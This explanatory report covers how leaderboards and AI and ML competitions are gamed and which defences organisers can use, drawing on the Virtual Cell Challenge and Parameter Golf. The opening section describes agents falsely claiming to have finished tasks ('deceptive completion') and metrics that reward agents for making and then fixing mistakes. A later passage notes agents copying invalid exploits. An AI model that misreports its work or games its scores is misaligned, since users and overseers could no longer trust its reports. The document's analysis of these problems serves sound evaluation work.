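AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can now compete too. They could make repeated attempts much easier, because an agent can write and test a new version of an entry without a person's help. *MLE-bench* awards agents medals by comparing their work with the private leaderboards of past Kaggle contests, so an agent that exploited a scoring formula could still win a medal.

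Arena launched a ranking for agents in June 2026, based largely on what happens during real tasks instead of on votes alone. Two of its measures were flawed. One recorded whether an agent fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got things right the first time earned nothing. The other measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed computer command, and ignored sessions in which no command failed. A developer who trained an agent on these scores could have taught it to make small mistakes and correct them. Arena does not report that anyone did, and it replaced both measures in September and October.

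An agent could also win votes by falsely claiming to have finished a task, because a visitor who asks for a program may vote before checking it. Arena calls this "deceptive completion". In October it introduced an Alignment Index that counts such cases, along with unauthorised actions and statements attributed to the wrong source.

IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models did well in the first results, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A month earlier, Claude models held the top three places in the general ranking by votes. The change in order means that a high position among voters is a poor guide to whether an agent will report its own work honestly. It is not evidence that anyone gamed the votes, because the two rankings cover different tasks and partly different models.

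## How did strategies shift when organisers changed what was measured?

Arena repaired its agent ranking by replacing individual measures, whereas Arc Institute changed the task, the data and the metrics all at once between its first and second Virtual Cell Challenges. In 2025, leading teams raised their scores by making their predictions far too large. In 2026, the leaders based their predictions on results adapted from real experiments on other cells.

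### A task without training examples

The 2025 entrants had data from 150 experiments in the same stem cell line they were tested on. For 2026, Arc Institute measured six cell lines from different tissues and released no examples of how any of them respond when researchers turn down a gene. Entrants received only the activity of each line's undisturbed cells and a list of genes. They could train on any other data, including their own private experiments.

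Arc chose this task because biologists often cannot experiment on the cells they care about. Some are too rare, some do not multiply outside the body, and some diseased cells die or change when kept in a dish. A useful model would use results from cells that are easy to study to predict results in the others.

The public leaderboard, which opened on 20 August, used three of the six cell lines. Arc released the final test set, covering the other three, on 22 October, and final predictions were due on 5 November. Teams therefore could not use leaderboard scores to tune their predictions for the final three.

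### Six metrics instead of three

The page for *cell_eval2*, Arc Institute's new scoring software, lists six metrics:

| What the metric scores | How it treats an exaggerated prediction |
|---|---|
| Whether a prediction resembles the right gene's effect more than other genes' effects (PDS, with cosine similarity) | Ignores it |
| Error in the predicted activity of genes, corrected for sampling noise | Penalises it, up to a cap |
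| Whether the predicted directions of change are right | Little direct effect |
| How far down the list of genes the directions stay right | Little direct effect |
| Overlap between the genes that respond in the prediction and in the experiment | Penalises it if more genes appear to respond |
| Error in the predicted fold changes | Penalises it |

The second column follows from what each metric measures. In the two-gene example from the 2025 contest, cosine similarity would match the unscaled prediction (0.5, 0.5) to the right gene. Multiplying the prediction by 100 would therefore not improve the PDS, and it would make the fold changes far too large.

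The cap on the second metric leaves a small part of the old problem, because an entry already at the cap could make larger errors without losing more on that metric, though the entrant would no longer have much reason to. The new software also seems to ignore the control cells that entrants supply, since its documentation describes their use as part of the old standard. If so, entrants can no longer make every gene seem to change by setting their controls close to zero.

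The fifth metric, called the Jaccard index, is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. It replaces the differential expression score (DES), which looked only at the strongest changes in an entry and so did not penalise a long list. Suppose 30 genes really respond. In this invented example, 12 of the 30 strongest changes in each entry are correct:

| Genes the entry shows as changed | Really changed genes among them | DES (2025) | Jaccard index (2026) |
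|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Arc rescales each of the six results so that 0 is the score of a baseline that predicts an average response, and 1 is the score of a repeat of the laboratory experiment. With x for the entry's result, b for the baseline's and r for the repeat's, the simplest rescaling of this kind is

(x − b)/(r − b).

In 2025, by contrast, the top of the scale was a perfect match, which measurement noise made impossible. The DES of about 0.39 that nathanlapierre731428 got from real cells comes to only about 0.32 on the 2025 scale, although no model could be expected to do much better. The new scale would put a result like that at 1. The new scale also makes the six metrics easier to combine, because a point on each represents a similar share of what is achievable.

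The final ranking uses an aggregate of the six metrics. If this is a plain average, a team with a score of 0.44 has covered an average of 44% of the distance from the average response to a repeat experiment. It could be much closer to the repeat experiment on some metrics than on others.

### What the leading teams did

DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the top seven teams approached the task. Illumina's AI laboratory won with a score of 0.4399, followed by FlowState with 0.3348 and X-team, from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics, with 0.3263. Illumina led FlowState by 0.1051, more than five times the 0.0198 gap between second and seventh place.

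The final test covered 300 genes in each of three cell lines. Other researchers had already published the results of reducing the activity of 277 of those genes in K562, a leukaemia line. Data from two other lines, HCT116 and HEK293T, covered 298 of them. Entrants could therefore look up how another kind of cell had responded for nearly every test gene. The hard part was predicting how the response would differ in the test lines.

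All of the top five began with these earlier experiments and adjusted them to suit the undisturbed state of the new cells. They differed mostly in the data they had and how they combined it:

| Place | Team | Experimental data | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | Its own atlas of more than 200 disease-related cell lines | Weighted earlier experiments by statistical analysis |
| 2 | FlowState | 222 public datasets from 128 studies, covering 86 cell contexts | Predicted direction, size and variation between cells separately |
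| 3 | X-team | Internal and outside data on more than 37 million cells | Combined a large neural network with earlier experiments |
| 6 | AgingLab | Public data on 32 cell contexts | Trained a model on the combined data |

Illumina used random-effects meta-analysis, a standard way to combine studies that may have measured genuinely different effects. In its usual form, each study gets a weight of

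1/(v + τ²),

where v is the uncertainty of that study's result, expressed as a variance, and τ² measures how much the true effect varies from study to study. If one experiment has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 4, and the true effect is the same everywhere, the first gets 80% of the weight. If the true effect also varies, with τ² = 4, its share falls to 62%. A very precise experiment on one kind of cell should not dominate the prediction for a different kind.

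FlowState was a team of two independent researchers, Sina Khodaveisi and Navid Bagheri, who had no large laboratory. The public datasets they used came from studies with different methods and sometimes different names for the same gene. If they had merged the data without adjustment, their model could have treated those technical differences as differences between cells. DeepTech深科技 reports that they worked hard to make the studies comparable.

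X-team combined predictions from its large neural network, X-Cell, with results from earlier experiments, then corrected the output for statistical bias. Nobody else in the top five built their entry around a large pretrained model.

The team in third place in 2025 had already started from other cells. In the team's research, Liu and colleagues tested K562 results that looked almost useless with the 2025 distance but got a PDS of nearly 0.8 with cosine similarity. Arc's switch to cosine similarity made real experiments on other cells more valuable, and teams no longer had to exaggerate the data to get credit.

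### Is it gaming to start from real experiments?

The task was to predict how unfamiliar cells would respond, and an experiment on another kind of cell is useful evidence about that. Arc had also expressly allowed entrants to use any data. It described a situation in which researchers can experiment on some cells but not others, and researchers in that situation would want to use this method.

Unlike the cell counts that some teams used in 2025, published results from K562 are available before anyone runs a new experiment. An entrant who uses them will probably still have that advantage outside the contest, at least for genes already studied.

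But a high score may still be a poor measure of how much the model contributed. DeepTech深科技 quotes David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory board, as saying that current models add little information beyond real measurements from another cell line. Arc's baseline of an average response does not test this well, because an entrant who copied K562 results without any modelling might beat it comfortably, as the PDS of nearly 0.8 suggests. A comparison with the best copied experiment would show more directly what the adaptation had added.

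Arc's analysis after the contest supports Burke's assessment. Arc compared the effects of turning down the same gene in different cell lines. The real effects had a similarity of 0.55, while those predicted by the ten leading models on the public leaderboard had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what the cell lines had in common but missed much of how they differed.

A model can make overly similar predictions across cell lines even if nobody is trying to exploit the metric. Suppose each response is the sum of a part shared by all cell lines and a part specific to one, and a model can predict only the shared part. To minimise its expected squared error, it should predict just the shared part for every cell line, which would give its predictions a similarity of 1. The excessive similarity is therefore better evidence that the models lacked knowledge than that their creators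 were gaming the score.

Models also did noticeably worse on U-87MG, a line of brain tumour cells. Turning down a gene in these cells changed a median of 102 other genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final lines. A model that mainly transfers common responses would likely struggle with a cell line that reacts so differently.

### How much did owning data matter?

Illumina had a large lead and an unusually large private collection of experiments. The company has a commercial reason to credit the collection, and did so in the title of its press release. Eyal Ben David, who leads the atlas project and was on the winning team, also attributed the result partly to the depth, variety and quality of the data.

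Independent research supports the importance of variety. Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale*, argued nine months before the results that models of cells fail mainly because their training data cover too few biological contexts, not because the models are too small. They reviewed studies in which simple methods did as well as complex ones within a single context, and analysed a leading model on a dataset of 22 million immune cells. They concluded that more data of the same kind would not solve the problem.

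The contest results fit this argument fairly well. Illumina, whose data covered more than 200 cell lines, finished first. FlowState, whose data covered 86 contexts, finished second, and AgingLab, with 32, finished sixth. But three teams are too few to establish a pattern, and their methods differed as well as their data.

Teams did not need private data to place highly. FlowState beat X-team, which had both internal experiments and a large model, and AgingLab used only public data and came sixth out of 805 teams. These results suggest that careful work on public data can make up for a moderate disadvantage in private data, but they do not show whether it could have overcome Illumina's advantage.

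Running Illumina's method on the public data alone would show whether its score came mainly from the method or from the additional data. If the score stayed near 0.44, the method would explain most of the result, and if it fell to around 0.33, the data would. Without this comparison, the ranking shows which team made the best predictions with all the resources it had, but not which team had the best method.

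### Small choices in a close ranking

Most of the leaders first predicted the average response, then had to turn it into simulated cells. Very different sets of cells can have the same average. If a gene's activity falls by 10% on average, every cell may have changed slightly, or a tenth of the cells may have stopped using the gene.

Arc found that two ways of generating cells from exactly the same average changes could produce scores 0.004 apart. This is twice the gap of about 0.002 between X-team, which won $25,000 for third place, and the fourth-placed team. The order of those two teams is therefore weak evidence about which predicted the average responses better, though the finding does not show that X-team won the prize through its method of generating cells. The effect is far too small to explain Illumina's lead.

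The choice matters because several of the metrics rely on a Wilcoxon rank-sum (Mann–Whitney) test for each gene, which compares the ranks of individual cells in the perturbed and control groups. Changing the variation between simulated cells can therefore change which genes appear to respond, even if every average stays the same.

In an extreme case, a team copies one predicted profile into every cell, as the 2025 winner did several times over. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues examined this practice using Arc's earlier software in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026). The statistical test treats the copies as independent cells, so a tiny predicted change can look highly significant.

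To see how, suppose the predicted activity of a gene is higher than that of 60 out of 100 control cells. A single simulated cell with this value is unremarkable. Its standardised test result is about 0.34, where anything beyond about 1.96 usually counts as significant. With n copies and m control cells, that result grows by a factor of

√[n(m + 2)/(n + m + 1)] ÷ √[1 − (n³ − n)/((n + m)³ − (n + m))].

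The second square root is the usual correction for tied ranks. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the factor is about 7.62, the figure that Panagopoulos and colleagues report. The result rises from 0.34 to about 2.6, although the copies contain no more information than the original. The software also corrects for the number of genes it tests, which makes significance harder to reach but does not remove the inflation.

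They applied the old software to eight methods and six datasets, one of them from the 2025 contest. Of the 620.9 million combinations of a suppressed gene and a measured gene, 67.1% passed the significance test. In 8.7% of the significant cases, though, the predicted activity differed from the controls by less than about 7%.

When Panagopoulos and colleagues varied the number of genes they evaluated from 50 to 4,000, the effect on rankings depended on the metric. For precision, which measures how many of the predicted genes really changed, the leading method changed in 86.7% of comparisons between the shortest and longest lists. For the other three metrics, it changed in no more than a third of comparisons. One of these, overlap, limited the predicted list to the number of genes that really changed, much as the DES did.

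The 2026 Jaccard index has no such limit, so copied profiles should be a worse choice than before. FlowState's separate component for variation between cells is the kind of work this metric encourages. But an entrant could also tune the variation to maximise the test score without making the cells more realistic, and a gain of 0.004 could come from either approach.

Even the winner predicted that far too many genes would respond. In real experiments on the public leaderboard's cell lines, turning down a gene typically changed between 22 and 44 others. Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500, and X-team's between 122 and 136. If 44 genes respond and an entry predicts 500, its Jaccard index cannot exceed 0.09, even if it includes all 44. Unless a repeat experiment also agrees poorly with the first, Illumina must have gained most of its lead on the other metrics.

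This could be a side effect of how the model generated cells, or of predicting many small changes. It could also have been a sensible compromise, since showing more genes might improve scores on the metrics for direction. The entry still won on a panel of six metrics despite being far from realistic on a basic property of the experiment.

The public leaderboard predicted the final ranking well overall. Across 638 teams, scores on the first three cell lines correlated strongly with scores on the last three. Ranks moved more within the top 20, where FlowState rose from fifth to second and X-team fell from second to third. Some movement is unsurprising when scores are this close, even if no team overfitted to the public cells.

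### Did the new metrics change the strategies?

Arc's 2026 metrics stopped rewarding exaggerated predictions, and DeepTech深科技's account of the leading teams mentions none that multiplied its predictions to raise its score. But the account appeared within weeks of the deadline, before the seventh-placed team had fully explained its method. In 2025, one team discovered only after the contest that it had benefited from a flaw in the AUPRC calculation, and a loophole in the 2026 metrics could take as long to emerge.

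It is also unclear from the contest how much of the change in strategy came from the metrics. Entrants had no training examples from the new cells, so they would have had a strong reason to use experiments on other cells under any formula. Those experiments covered nearly all the test genes, which made the approach unusually practical. The leaders might have made similar predictions under the 2025 formula and then multiplied them at the end.

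Arc Institute could learn more by scoring the 2026 entries under both systems. Teams would not need to submit again, because the new software still includes the three metrics from 2025. Large changes in rank would show that the choice of metric affected the result, but not what teams would have built under the old rules.

Entrants can train on a panel of metrics as well as on a single one. *CellRFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning models of cells with evaluation scores as rewards. Improving one score sometimes improved another and sometimes made it worse, and combining complementary rewards could improve measures not used in training. A panel should therefore be hardest to exploit when a trick that raises one score lowers another. In 2025, multiplying predictions improved the PDS but worsened the MAE, and it helped entrants only because the floor at zero removed the penalty. Metrics that rise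 together offer less protection. Two of Arc's six metrics score the direction of change, and if they move together, a plain average gives direction a third of the total weight.

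## What can organisers do, and what does each defence cost?

Arc Institute could improve its metrics for 2026 because entrants had already exposed the flaws in the old ones. An organiser running its first contest doesn't have that help, and the easiest time to look for flaws is before anyone enters.

### Before the contest opens

An organiser can begin by scoring some deliberately bad entries, along with one that should be nearly perfect. Simple tests of this kind would have revealed several of the flaws that entrants later exploited:

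| Test entry | Result the organiser should want | What the test would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, unchanged | A poor score | Dog photographs get an FID of zero |
| The same output for every item | No better than a weak baseline | One vague sentence scores 0.60 on hidden prompts |
| A reasonable entry multiplied by 100 | A much lower score | The 2025 cell discrimination score (PDS) rises |
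| Average cells with altered controls | A score near zero | An entry with no predictions scores about 10 out of 100 |
| A repeat of the real experiment | Close to full marks | Real cells get a DES of only about 0.39 |

These tests take little work because nobody has to build a good model. They miss tricks the organiser hasn't thought of, such as the "lucrarea" strings in the prompt-recovery contest, although an automated search for high-scoring text might have found those before launch. Most of the evidence for such tests comes from hindsight. The organiser has to repeat the tests after every fix. Kaggle cubed its similarity scores because it knew they were too generous, but the vague sentence in the table still scored 0.60 after that change.

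Organisers also need to check their data for leaks. Sculley and colleagues describe leaks from more than a decade of Kaggle contests. In one contest, entrants looked for artificial signals hidden in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so entrants could infer the labels from the timestamps. They had also stored the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, which left a tiny but detectable difference in the averages.

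If the score combines several metrics, each one should still matter when an entry does badly on it. The floor at zero in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge made large errors free, but removing it would have given the leaders scores of about −5,100. One compromise, for an error e and a baseline error b, is

(b − e)/(b + e).

This formula gives 1 for a perfect entry, 0 for the baseline and −0.5 for three times the baseline error, and it never falls below −1. A larger error always lowers the score, but going from 50 to 150 times the baseline error lowers it by less than 0.03. The formula is therefore better at deterring entrants from starting to exaggerate than at restraining those who already do.

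Outside reviewers can also look for problems. NeurIPS, a large AI conference that hosts contests, has them assess every proposal. Its *2026 Competition Track Reviewing Guidelines* cover metrics, baselines, leaks and safeguards against gaming. They do not call for organisers to supply scores for bad test entries, which would give reviewers firmer evidence.

### Writing rules about optimisation

Some tricks are easier to ban than to prevent by changing the scoring formula, but the organiser has to describe them clearly. OpenAI had to work out its rules during Parameter Golf, a contest it ran in March and April 2026. Entrants trained small language models for up to ten minutes on eight powerful graphics processors, and the model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was the average number of bits a model needed to encode each byte of unseen web text. A model uses −log₂ p bits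 to encode text to which it gave probability p, so better predictions earn lower scores.

The contest opened without a complete set of rules, according to leon2k2k2k, in *Parameter Golf*. As entrants found new ways to lower their scores, a community discussion produced four requirements:

- A prediction may depend only on earlier text.
- The probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to 1.
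- A program may learn from the test text only after it has been scored on that text.
- It may score each piece of text only once.

The probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose, for example, that a model gives a 25% probability to each of four two-letter continuations that start with different letters. Each starting letter should then get 25%. Some entrants took the square root of each probability, which gives each letter 50% and a total of 200%. They blended these inflated numbers with predictions from an older text-compression method and reported scores between 0.8 and 1.0, while the best valid entry of the whole contest scored 1.0565. leon2k2k2k writes that the compression method brought no gain once the probabilities were correct.

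These requirements define what makes a score valid, so they also cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. A program can check some of the requirements, whereas reviewers enforcing the dog contest's ban on memorisation GANs had to decide what a network's designer had intended.

Good rules still leave borderline cases. Some Parameter Golf entrants updated their models on text that had already been scored, which the rules allowed. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes such entries as valid but needing careful review. An organiser that wants a simpler contest could ban all learning during the test, but this would exclude some interesting methods.

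### Limiting what entrants learn from their scores

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt show how someone could exploit the feedback from a public leaderboard without building a model. Suppose the task is to label 4,000 hidden items as 0 or 1. The attacker submits many sets of random labels, keeps those that are right at least half the time, and takes a majority vote on each item. The remaining sets are slightly better than chance on these items, and voting combines their small advantages.

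The combined entry would look about 51% accurate after 10 random submissions, 54% after 100 and 58% after 500. On fresh data it would be right only half the time. The false gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, so an organiser has to cut the submission limit by three-quarters to halve the gain. A stricter limit gives honest teams fewer chances to test their ideas, and entrants can evade it with extra accounts.

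Rounding the scores offers limited protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if each reported score is within 1/√n of the real one, where n is the number of hidden items. For 4,000 items that is about 0.016, so rounding to two decimal places would not prevent the attack. Much coarser rounding would hide real progress.

Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder mechanism, shows a team a new score only when it has clearly beaten its previous best. Scores here are error rates, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and the software handles each submission as follows:

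1. It calculates the entry's error on the hidden data.
2. It subtracts η from the best score it has shown the team so far.
3. If the new error is below that result, it rounds the error to the nearest multiple of η and shows it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it shows the old best again.

The first submission always gets a score. With a step size of 0.01, a short run might look like this:

| Submission | Error on the hidden data | Needed for a new score | Score shown |
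|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.312 | Any error | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.305 | Below 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.296 | Below 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.291 | Below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.287 | Below 0.29 | 0.29 |

After its second submission, the team knows only that it has not improved enough. It would have seen the same 0.31 if the entry's error had been 0.50. Random submissions therefore reveal very little, because few of them beat the current best and each success makes the next one less likely.

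Blum and Hardt compare the score shown with the true error of the team's best entry so far. After k submissions, the probability that the two differ by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4k/η) + 1).

With a suitable step size, the Ladder keeps the difference to at most (log(kn)/n)^⅓, up to a constant factor. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, the Ladder can stay accurate over a very large number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the difference can grow like √(k/n).

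However, the guarantee is loose for a contest of normal size. With 4,000 hidden items and 1,000 submissions, the formula guarantees accuracy only to within a little over 20 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing accuracy to within five points would require several hundred thousand items.

In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the mechanism showed only a small bias, while Kaggle's usual method made the random labels look far better than they were. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size. A new entry has to beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two entries' errors on each item.

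The drawback for honest teams is that they can't see small improvements, but many of those would be noise anyway. Blum and Hardt reanalysed a Kaggle photo-quality contest and compared the public leader with the next nine entries on the private data. Only two of the nine differed significantly from the leader.

Extra accounts weaken the Ladder because each gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the organiser would need about ten times as much if a team had ten accounts.

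The guarantee also assumes that the score is an average over separate items, each with a limited range. This is true of the similarity scores for guessed prompts but not of FID, which scores a whole collection of pictures at once. The Ladder also protects only against scores that don't hold up on new data. The "lucrarea" strings worked on any similar set of hidden prompts, so their gain of up to 0.05 would have passed as a real improvement.

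### Should an organiser repair a metric during the contest?

If entrants find a flaw after the contest opens, the organiser can change the rules, which wastes some of the entrants' work, or leave them alone and let more people exploit the flaw. Later changes usually waste more work, while leaving the rules alone does less harm late in the contest because less time remains to exploit the flaw.

*Return to the Competition* describes how a rule change can hurt an entrant. Its author, Maio, had reached a Parameter Golf score of 0.9642 with a cache of short sequences that had already appeared in the text, and had almost run out of money for computing. On 27 March, nine days after the contest opened, the organisers retroactively banned such caches. The ban put the entry at risk on the day Maio published an article about it.

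Waiting would also have wasted work, because most entrants used AI agents to help write their programs. OpenAI reports that when an invalid entry scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied its method and kept developing it. At busy times, hundreds of entries arrived in a day. An early ban therefore probably saved more work than it destroyed, although OpenAI could have avoided much of the loss by publishing the four requirements at the start.

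Arc Institute made the opposite choice in 2025, when it kept its scoring formula and added the Generalist Prize. This respected the original terms, but the main prizes still went to entries that could make large errors without a scoring penalty.

Organisers can more easily justify fixing a programming mistake, like the one Arc corrected in its PDS code, than changing a bad formula, because entrants prepared for the published formula, not for the mistake. For other flaws, an organiser can limit the unfairness by stating at the start that it may ban exploits and how much notice it will give.

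### After the deadline

An organiser can collect the test data after entrants have finished, so nobody can train on it. Sculley and colleagues give the example of the Konwinski Prize, a contest in fixing software problems. The organisers froze the entries for three months, then tested them on problems people had reported in the meantime. In a contest to predict what proteins do, the organisers waited months for laboratories to publish the answers. This prevents leaks very effectively, but it delays the result and doesn't stop tricks that work on any data.

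The organiser can catch such tricks by rescoring the entries with a hidden metric, provided it doesn't share the public metric's weakness. In the dog contest, the hidden metric used NASNet and did share that weakness. Some honest teams also dropped many places after the switch, for reasons they could not have predicted.

Reading the code is more reliable when the trick is visible in it, but it takes a lot of expert time. Bai and colleagues call their review of the dog entries extremely labour-intensive. OpenAI could not inspect every Parameter Golf entry, so it used an AI program to flag suspicious ones for people to examine. It also reran every entry that set a record.

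Rerunning an entry can confirm its score, but not that the score is fair. On 30 April, several entries beat the Parameter Golf record by a wide margin. leon2k2k2k explains that many teams had copied a data-preparation script with the wrong default setting, which put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data. A rerun with the same script would have produced the same score. The organisers disqualified the affected entries, though most of their creators had not known about the mistake.

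Unchecked entries can mislead later researchers. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed 1,810 submissions, of which OpenAI had verified 61. They excluded 48 with scores below 0.9 as probable leaks. Among the remaining leading entries, blending in a simple model of short word sequences showed the clearest benefit and was associated with an improvement of 0.080. But their cutoff would have kept entries like Maio's, and leon2k2k2k describes several invalid methods of this type whose correct versions brought little or no gain. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from invalid scores.

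People can judge qualities that a formula misses, and a shortlist limits how many entries they have to judge. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, received 731 submissions and scored them automatically. The organisers then considered the ten best entries that came with explanations, along with leading models from outside the contest, and chose five systems for a human jury.

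A shortlist only works if good entries can get onto it. If clarkkev's account of the drawing contest is right, a jury that saw just the top five would have had only one honest entry to choose from. Raters can also fail to notice copying. Bai and colleagues collected 50,000 human ratings of dog pictures, but only for entries that had not copied. Raters who didn't know the training set would probably have given the copied pictures top marks, since they were real photographs of dogs.

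Finally, entrants need a way to appeal a penalty, as they had in the dog contest. But appeals correct only scores that are too low, because no team will complain that its own score is too high.

### Combining several metrics

Using several metrics makes gaming harder because an entrant needs either one trick that works on several of them or a separate trick for each. How many metrics they must game depends on how the organiser combines the results.

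Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, studied a similar problem with two collections of tests for language models. They asked how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it in first place. They assumed that the model would then get full marks on those tests and the same scores as before on the rest. These are the medians across all the models:

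| How the organiser combines the results | MMLU (57 tests) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tests in each head-to-head comparison | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A model's win rate on a test is the share of models that it equals or beats. Without ties, ranking models by mean win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average rank. Average scores are easier to manipulate than mean win rates because a developer can target the tests with the most room for improvement, and a large gain on one can make up for poor results on others.

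The same effect appears in an invented contest with three entries and three metrics. Entry A uses a trick that gives it a perfect score on the first metric:

| Entry | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average score | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 |

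A has the highest average score but comes last on average rank. It would still come last if its perfect score came from a genuine breakthrough, because ranks don't reflect the size of a lead.

Correlated metrics can undo this protection. Suppose the organiser adds three more metrics that always rank the entries in the same order as the first. A now comes first on four of the six metrics, and its average rank improves to 1.67. B's average worsens to 1.83 and C's to 2.50, so A wins. A long list of metrics is therefore no safer than a short one if the same trick improves the scores on most of them.

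Extra entries can also change the result. With the original three metrics, suppose three weaker copies of A enter the contest, placing just behind A on the first metric and last on the other two. B and C each drop three places on the first metric, so their average ranks become 2.67 and 3.00. A stays at 2.33 and wins, although none of the original scores has changed. One team could do this deliberately with extra accounts, or it could happen by accident if several teams used the same published trick.

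Head-to-head comparisons prevent that problem. B beats A on two of the three metrics and beats C on two of the three, however many copies of A enter. But this method can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also does not protect against correlated metrics, since A would beat B on four of the six metrics in the larger panel.

Gordienko and colleagues note that HELM, a widely used set of language-model tests, replaced mean win rate with average scores in 2025. Its organisers disliked that a model's result depended on which other models took part and reacted strongly to small changes in scores. The switch fixed those problems but abandoned the method that Gordienko and colleagues found hardest to manipulate. Organisers could instead use other methods, such as the eight in *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), but they would still have to decide which weakness matters least in their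 contest.

### Are competitions the best way to evaluate generative AI?

Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions are the gold standard for testing generative models. In their view, a model's ability to handle tasks it has never seen matters most, so the biggest danger is that the test has leaked into its training data. Every major language model they tried contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. They therefore propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has posted it online or sent it to a model over the internet.

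By that standard, a published benchmark can't stay reliable for long. In a competition, thousands of teams attempt a new task at the same time, before the answers can spread. The teams also watch for mistakes and discuss them publicly. In one recent year, the median featured Kaggle contest had 1,400 forum messages. Sculley and colleagues accept that if a test's data stay secret, other researchers can't repeat it exactly, and suggest repeating the process with new tasks instead.

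One objection they consider is that a deadline may exclude better methods that take longer to develop. They reply that combining the submissions in Kaggle contests has brought little or no improvement over the best ones, which suggests that entrants had already extracted nearly all they could from the data. However, combining entries would also bring little improvement if they all exploited the same flaw, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that a high score reflects good work.

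Another objection is that companies learn more from using a model than from any independent test. Sculley and colleagues agree that this is unavoidable in highly specialised fields, but argue that controlled comparisons let everyone learn why some methods work better than others.

They also argue that organisers have strong reasons to choose good metrics. Their example is a contest to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines break down. Entrants improved on the best existing method by 25% in four weeks, and their methods also worked on much longer molecules outside the contest. This is good evidence, but the task had measurable right answers. The prompt-recovery and drawing contests also kept their test data hidden, and leading entrants still found ways to exploit the scoring. Preventing leaks makes a contest more rigorous, but it doesn't make a good metric easier to choose.

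Competitions also restrict which models can take part. Running entries on an isolated server protects the test data, but excludes models that their developers offer only over the internet. Limits on computing power exclude still more. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, nine of the ten best entries used a compressed version of the same 14-billion-parameter model, the largest that fitted the limit. The best of them scored more than twice as high as the organisers' strongest baseline with that model, so the entries showed a lot about how to use a small model well. The organisers had to test the strongest models separately to learn how they performed.

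### Matching defences to exploits

| Defence | Works best against | Does little against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad test entries before launch | Copying, constant answers, rescaling | Tricks nobody has thought of | A little staff time |
| Penalties without a floor | Sacrificing one metric to raise another | Tricks that raise every metric | Careful choice of formula |
| Rules on what makes a score valid | Known loopholes, impossible probabilities | Violations that nobody checks | Review and disputes |
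| Submission limits | Repeated guessing | Tricks that work first time, extra accounts | Less feedback for honest teams |
| Ladder mechanism | Overfitting to the public ranking | Flaws in the formula | Hidden small improvements |
| Rule changes during the contest | Spreading exploits | Damage already done | Lost work and trust |
| Test data collected after the deadline | Leaked or memorised answers | Flaws in the formula | Weeks or months of delay |
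| Hidden second metric | Tricks specific to one metric | Weaknesses that both metrics share | Less predictable results |
| Code review | Deliberate copying, hidden text | Honest mistakes in shared data scripts | Many hours of expert work |
| Human jury | Nonsense text, ugly or distorted pictures | Copies of good work | Small shortlist, paid raters |
| Appeals | Unfair penalties | Undeserved high scores | Extra time before prizes |
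| Average rank across several metrics | Specialists in one metric | Correlated metrics, duplicate entries | No credit for a large lead |
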